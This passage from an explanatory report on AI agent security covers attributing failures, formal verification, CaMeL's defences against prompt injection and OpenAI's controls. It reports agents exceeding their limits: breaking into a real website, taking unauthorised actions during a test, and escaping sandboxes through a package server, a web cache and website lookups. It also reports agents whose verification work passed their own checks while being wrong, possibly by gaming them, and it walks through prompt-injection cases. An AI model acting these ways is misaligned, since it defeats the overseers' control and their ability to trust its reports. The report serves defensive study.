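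| Would correct code have been enough? | Would a well-behaved model have been enough? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The software was at fault |
| No | Yes | The model was at fault |
| Yes | Yes | The failure needed both faults |
| No | No | Either fault was enough to cause the failure, or the cause was something else, such as a person's decision |

"Correct" has to mean that the code does what its designers intended. Otherwise a critic could blame the software for every failure by imagining a stricter sandbox. To detect boundary errors, the investigator can ask the first question again, this time assuming the rule was drawn in the right place.

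A failure that requires both a software bug and a mistake by the model gets two labels, "software defect" and "model behaviour". Suppose a clinic uses an agent to answer its email, and a policy engine is meant to ensure that the agent sends the list of appointments only to staff. Because of a bug, the engine checks only the part of an address before the @ sign. An outsider whose address begins with a nurse's name sends an email with hidden instructions that ask for the list. The model follows them, and the engine lets the message through. The leak would not have happened if the engine had checked the whole address or if the model had ignored the hidden instructions.

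Now suppose there was no attacker, and a receptionist asked the agent to send the list to the nurse but mistyped the end of the address. Correct code would still have prevented the leak. A well-behaved model would probably have sent the message, because it had no reason to doubt the address. In this version, only the software is at fault.

If the agent had instead sent the list to the wrong nurse, the corrected engine would have allowed it because that nurse was on the staff. Only a better model would have prevented the mistake, unless the clinic should have limited the list to the nurse on duty. In that case, the rule also contained a boundary error.

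The policy engine has the same bug in all of these versions, so a vulnerability database would contain the same entry each time. But the software, the model or both may have caused the leak, depending on the incident. This is one reason a count of flaws cannot be used as a count of failures.

#### Applying the test to real incidents

OpenAI (2026) described two cases from outside tests of its models' hacking abilities that show where the attribution test is easy to apply and where it is hard. In one of Irregular's misconfigured environments, a model that had been told it had no internet access broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional target. An environment that was really offline would have prevented this. It is less clear whether a well-behaved model would have avoided the break-in, because that depends on whether the model should have noticed that the site was real.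 OpenAI says its model mistook the site for part of the simulation. Anthropic initially said much the same about its own models in Irregular's tests, but later concluded that it had been too confident.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected a test of AI agents to the internet. The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions involving real outside accounts and services. Correcting the code would not have helped, because the connection worked as intended. A more cautious model would have stayed within the test. The institute's instructions may also have contributed, since they did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

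Outsiders can rarely apply the test confidently. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that investigators need records of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material such as the chain of thought. The paper gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the program around it doesn't pass on all the error messages. Without a record of what the model received, an investigator would probably conclude that the model was bad at programming.

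### Flaws found and flaws exploited

A count of flaws also does not measure how often attackers use them. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel flaw, for example, had a severity score of 9.9 out of 10 but no known attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of real attacks. In 2026 it added several flaws in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents.

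One of these, CVE-2026-33017, let outsiders build public workflows without logging in and insert their own code. CISA added it to the catalogue in March and set a deadline of April 8 for applying the vendor's fix or another remedy, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). CISA added CVE-2026-55255 in July, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). In August it added CVE-2026-9198, which let an attacker without an account run code by combining several of Langflow's functions, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

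As described, both the March and August flaws can be exploited without involving a model. An attacker contacts the Langflow server directly, as with the unprotected control servers in AutoAgent and OpenCode. Attackers have therefore found conventional bugs in agent software worth exploiting.

The catalogue does not give the number of victims, and Langflow is a tool for building agents, not for restraining them. The catalogue also can't show whether attacks through a model are rarer. An attack on a server tends to leave traces that security teams know how to find. A successful prompt injection may leave only a few sentences in a document and an action that the agent had permission to take. If nobody logged what the model read, there may be no evidence for adding the flaw to the catalogue.

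## What reduces these bugs, and by how much?

No study seems to have measured how many real incidents a given remedy prevents. Researchers have measured narrower things, such as how many bugs a method finds, how many attacks a design blocks, and how much work an agent can still do with the protection on. Some of these results are very good, but the best come from small components with a precisely defined job.

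### Proving a small component correct

A test shows only that a program works on the inputs tested. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical description of what the program should do, called a specification, and prove that the program matches it on every input. A separate program, the proof checker, then confirms each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a deliberately small operating-system kernel. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it was the first general-purpose kernel with a complete proof that its C code matches its specification. It has roughly 10,000 lines of C, which comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that a guard be small enough to analyse completely. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and a little hand-written assembly worked correctly, so a fault in any of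 these could still break the guarantee.

Codex has about 110 times as many lines of code as seL4, and even seL4's proof took a lot of work. A developer who wants this kind of assurance for a harness therefore has to put the important decisions into a small core and prove only that part, as *Agenra* does.

People also have to check that the proof is about the right thing. *PerMIT*, the design for protecting an agent's memory, proves theorems about a model of the system in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. No machine checked that this model matches the design in the paper, and some cases have only a conventional written proof. Lean also gives only a warning when part of a proof is missing, so *PerMIT* publishes a list of everything its theorems depend on.

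AI is making proofs much easier to write. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents running mostly on Claude Opus 5.5 built a set of checkers, programs that verify the answers of other software so that nobody has to trust that software. The agents wrote about 45,000 lines in the proof language Isabelle and 87,000 in the programming language Rust.

In several cases, the agents' work passed their own checks but was wrong. One checker passed verification even though its output code could print the wrong verdict. A parser passed its tests even when the researchers used their method to plant three serious faults in it. Independent review and further testing caught these problems. The researchers could not tell whether the agents had made honest mistakes or had gamed the checks, so they designed their process to withstand both.

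### Testing a policy engine against a proved model

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing access rules. An application sends Cedar's engine a request that names the requester, the action and the resource. The engine allows the request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. A harness could use such an engine to check an agent's tool calls.

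Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024) checked the engine without proving its production code correct. They first wrote a short model of it in Lean and proved, for example, that a request matching a "forbid" rule is always denied. They wrote the production version separately in Rust, with optimisations, more helpful error messages and some parts that the model leaves out, such as the parser. Every day they run both versions on millions of randomly generated rules and requests and look for different answers. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693.

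| How the developers found the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Building the model and proving theorems about it | 4 |
| Comparing the production code with the model | 10 |
| Testing the production code for properties it should have, such as reading back a rule it has printed without changing it | 11 |

The paper also lists nine bugs that the random tests missed, so the tests caught 21 of the 30 listed bugs, or 70%. The real share is probably lower, because the lists can't include bugs that every method missed.

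One of the nine bugs was in the operator that checks things like whether a user belongs to a group. A mistake there is serious in a policy engine, but the random inputs never triggered it. Other bugs involved malformed rules, which the tests did not generate. Proof and testing therefore complement each other. The proof work revealed that a validator could run forever on certain inputs, which the random tests were extremely unlikely to hit, while the tests revealed mistakes in code that had no formal model.

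Cedar also deliberately ignores any rule that causes an error, for example because someone misspelled a field name, and this could surprise an administrator. A misspelled "forbid" rule can therefore let through requests it was meant to block. The theorem that a matching "forbid" rule always wins still holds, because the broken rule never matched. Cedar's validator catches such misspellings in advance, but only if administrators use it.

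*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) applies the same method to software that governs AI agents. The comparison exposed a defect within the first 188 random inputs. The defect was in the connection between two subsystems, and the developers' ordinary tests had missed it. The software now agrees with its specification on more than 70,000 inputs, about 10,000 for each of seven properties.

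This is weaker evidence than seL4's, although the paper calls the two standards the same. seL4's proof covers the code itself and every possible input. If one random input in 3,300 triggered a bug, a run of 10,000 would still miss it about 5% of the time, and attackers search for those rare inputs. Even so, this kind of testing seems well worth doing, since it found a production bug after 188 tries.

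### Moving decisions from the model to an interpreter

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, protects agents from prompt injection without relying on a model to recognise an attack. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder.

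A "privileged" model sees only this request and turns it into a short program, which fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where every value came from. The address came from an email that anyone could have written, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted. A rule on the email tool then blocks the message, or asks the user, unless the address is already on a trusted list.

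Instructions hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before anyone opened the email. They could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, and CaMeL's developers later pointed out this gap in his design. The interpreter's tracking closes this gap. However, someone has to write and maintain the rules, and users may start approving everything if the agent asks too often.

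#### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with and without CaMeL's rules. The totals differ because some runs did not finish.

| Setup | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, rules off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5, rules off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
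| GPT-5.2, rules on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, rules on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

With the rules off, five of 622 attacks succeeded, or 0.8%, so the split between planning and reading provides most of the protection on this test. In two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain. The rules stopped the remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. A bank might accept that reduction, since a single successful attack could result in an unauthorised payment, but many users would probably switch the rules off.

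#### What a bug in the interpreter would cost

CaMeL makes the interpreter part of the trusted computing base. If a bug marked an attacker's address as trusted, every rule that relied on that mark would fail until someone fixed the bug. The privileged model could not detect the error, because the design withholds the address from it.

Garby and colleagues found two flaws of this general type, which could leak secrets. The first occurs when a program leaves a value unchanged. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" if a customer's balance is low. The interpreter marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes", which reveals that the balance isn't low, but the interpreter still treats the variable as public.

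The second flaw was outside the interpreter, in an ordinary loop that retried failed programs. Whether the rules blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so each attempt could reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it. A single answer reveals little, but nothing tracked how much was revealed across attempts. In principle, 20 attempts could distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, enough to identify a balance of up to about a million dollars to the nearest dollar.

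To rule out such flaws, Garby and colleagues built an interpreter in Lean and proved that untrusted data cannot influence protected actions and that secrets cannot leak. Both guarantees have exceptions for flows that a program explicitly permits and for those that work by stopping the program from finishing. The same interpreter is the harness that calls the model. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules turned off, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

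In both cases, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had marked the file as trusted because the task required it. The proof still held, but it did not cover whether the bill was genuine. The proof also depends on developers labeling their data sources correctly and putting checks on sensitive tools.

#### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

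CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents. The first read job applications from a database, the second coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but then put a summary of them into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, including an attacker's order to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

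All three interpreters worked as designed, so this is a boundary error. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by giving agents a separate channel for untrusted data and making the interpreter keep that data out of the instructions. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new channel. The new interpreter inherits the first flaw that Garby and colleagues found.

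The protection lowers success rates less for stronger models. On a test of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest.

An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to protect this way, because the plan has to cover screens the planner will never see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in AgentDojo. The paper's system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer it with a fake cookie notice, because the plan already contained a branch for closing cookie notices. *Operationalizing CaMeL*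 (2025) lists other gaps, including that CaMeL treats the first prompt as trusted even though it may contain text from an attacker.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL may detect that the approval is missing only after a long investigation. CaMeLoT checks every path through the plan before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the model so that the model can repair the plan. To keep the check manageable, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

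### Blocking by default and adding layers

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a plan to secure its research systems. Most of it follows the principle of blocking whatever nobody has approved:

- Research machines may connect only to approved destinations, and technical controls stop high-risk tests from reaching the internet even indirectly.
- High-risk code runs in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the machine and another around the whole cluster.
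- Agents and compromised services cannot change their own network limits.
- If a serious alert goes off and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last rule makes a human decision fail closed. In June 2026, staff let a test continue after an alert. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to do so. OpenAI is also working on software that stops a test if nobody answers an alert.

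Using several layers helps more when they fail independently. If two layers each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if both contain the same exception, an attacker needs only one flaw to get past both. In July that exception was the package server, which OpenAI's network controls allowed agents to contact.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to that server was "entirely unnecessary". He said the agents should have asked a person or another agent outside the sandbox to place the software in a read-only folder. His suggestion seems right for ExploitGym, which had a fixed set of 898 tasks, so OpenAI could probably have identified most of the required packages in advance. It would be less practical for open-ended work, and any agent that handled the requests would become part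 of the trusted base. OpenAI's decision to remove the server supports Keirstead's main point.

The Stack also reports that an OpenAI engineer gave a public talk on July 1 about using micro virtual machines to contain overzealous agents. The company clearly understood the danger, but a stronger sandbox did not help with a server that the sandbox was supposed to reach.

OpenAI's plan still lets some high-risk tests use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. In May, agents with access to the company's existing web cache used it to build a relay on Hugging Face that could reach other sites. The new restrictions may prevent that, but the service needs the scrutiny that the package server should have had.

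There is little evidence yet of how well the plan works. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it developed that monitoring with hindsight. The monitoring also relies partly on the models' chain of thought, which training errors like those at Anthropic and OpenAI could make less revealing. In September, an agent got online through website lookups, so the company had not closed every indirect route to the internet. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop it, but the 30-minute limit starts only when staff receive an alert, so they may not have broken the rule.

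### Using AI to repair the code

AI agents can also write the repairs. Ma and colleagues tested this on the 41 flaws in their dataset that an attacker can exploit only through a language model, and on 75 flaws in AI software that an attacker can exploit without one. They tried all 20 combinations of five repair programs and four models. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked several versions of the attack and the software still worked normally.

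The average success rate was 25.8% for flaws that need a model and 36.6% for the others, a gap of 10.8 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 15.5 points for conventional flaws outside AI software. The best combination, the OpenHands agent with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI has released several stronger models since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

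Among the agents' failed attempts that produced a patch, 72.3% passed either the functionality tests or the security tests, but not both. In 219 cases the software still worked but an attack got through, and in 120 the patch stopped the attacks but broke something useful. (The paper describes the 72.3% as a share of all generated patches, but its table of failures shows that the figure excludes successful ones.)

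One flaw in the LlamaIndex library let a model's database query create files on the computer. An agent repaired it by rejecting queries that contained dangerous words, which also blocked harmless queries with a word such as "attach" in a column name. The human developers configured the database to block the dangerous operation itself, regardless of how the query was worded. Their repair is better because it works where the damage would occur, but it's harder for an agent to find if it concentrates on the text of the attack.

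Repairs to the model-dependent flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14. The extra length may explain part of the gap, but the odds of success were still lower after the researchers adjusted for severity, programming language and other factors.

Companies are starting to use AI to look for such flaws too. OpenAI says its models now search its research infrastructure for vulnerabilities and test whether its controls work. Its report does not include the number of flaws found, so the benefit for safety software remains unmeasured.

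### Can a proof catch a boundary in the wrong place?

The main objection to formal verification is that it shows only that code does what its designers intended. Code can be proved correct and still contain a boundary error, and such errors are common. Six of the seven sandbox flaws found by the security company Pillar were boundary errors, so proving that the products matched their designs would have prevented only the other one. In the attack on Claude Cowork, a formally verified kernel would have removed the flaw that gave the agent administrator rights inside its virtual machine, but not the connection to the Mac's entire disk.

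The objection is weaker when researchers state the guarantee for the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues defined safety from injected instructions for a group of agents. They then proved that, under mild assumptions, no group of two or more agents with an untrusted data source meets that definition, even if each agent is safe alone. The proof revealed this boundary error because the definition included the messages between agents.

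Formal tools can check rules as well as code. Cedar can translate two sets of rules into logic and search for any request that one allows and the other refuses. An administrator who tidies up a long policy can use this to find out whether the change accidentally gave someone more access, but not whether the old policy was sensible.

A proof can help only after someone has thought of the right guarantee. Cowork's network filter correctly enforced "connect only to approved addresses", but users needed the guarantee "send files only to my own account". Once Anthropic recognised this, it could enforce the rule with ordinary code.

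### Are the old remedies enough?

Parameterised queries, allowlists, small trusted components and default refusal predate language models, and they would have prevented many of the failures described in earlier sections. CaMeL largely applies established ideas in a new way, and the security expert Bruce Schneier described it as seemingly "an important advance" in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025). OpenAI concluded from its incident that limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever.

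Christodorescu and colleagues accept these principles but argue that agents make them harder to apply. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. If a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project, the right policy lets it only open that issue and write in the comment box. When the user then asks for a summary, the policy should change, but by then the agent may have read an attacker's text. That text could mislead software that works out the new policy from the conversation.

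It is also unclear where to enforce the policy. A rule about mouse clicks is useless if the same click can close a window or delete a file. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system for web browsers that instead checks the messages sent to websites, where the meaning of an action is clearer. The old remedies leave these gaps because proving that a policy engine works correctly does not show that it was given a good policy.

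Others think alignment will matter most as models improve. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, while 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1. A capable agent that tries to get around its restrictions will also find flaws that human testers missed, as OpenAI's agents did twice with the package server.

But GPT-5.5 got its perfect score against a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the score as evidence of general resistance, and cite a large public competition in which people found successful attacks on every leading model tested. Better alignment also would not make up for a missing audit log or a filter that someone had switched off.

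Alignment matters more when nobody can write an agent's limits down as rules. Code can stop an agent from paying anyone outside a list of approved suppliers, however badly the model behaves. But if the user asks the agent to pay any new bill that arrives, the code has no list to check, and the agent has to judge whether each bill is real.
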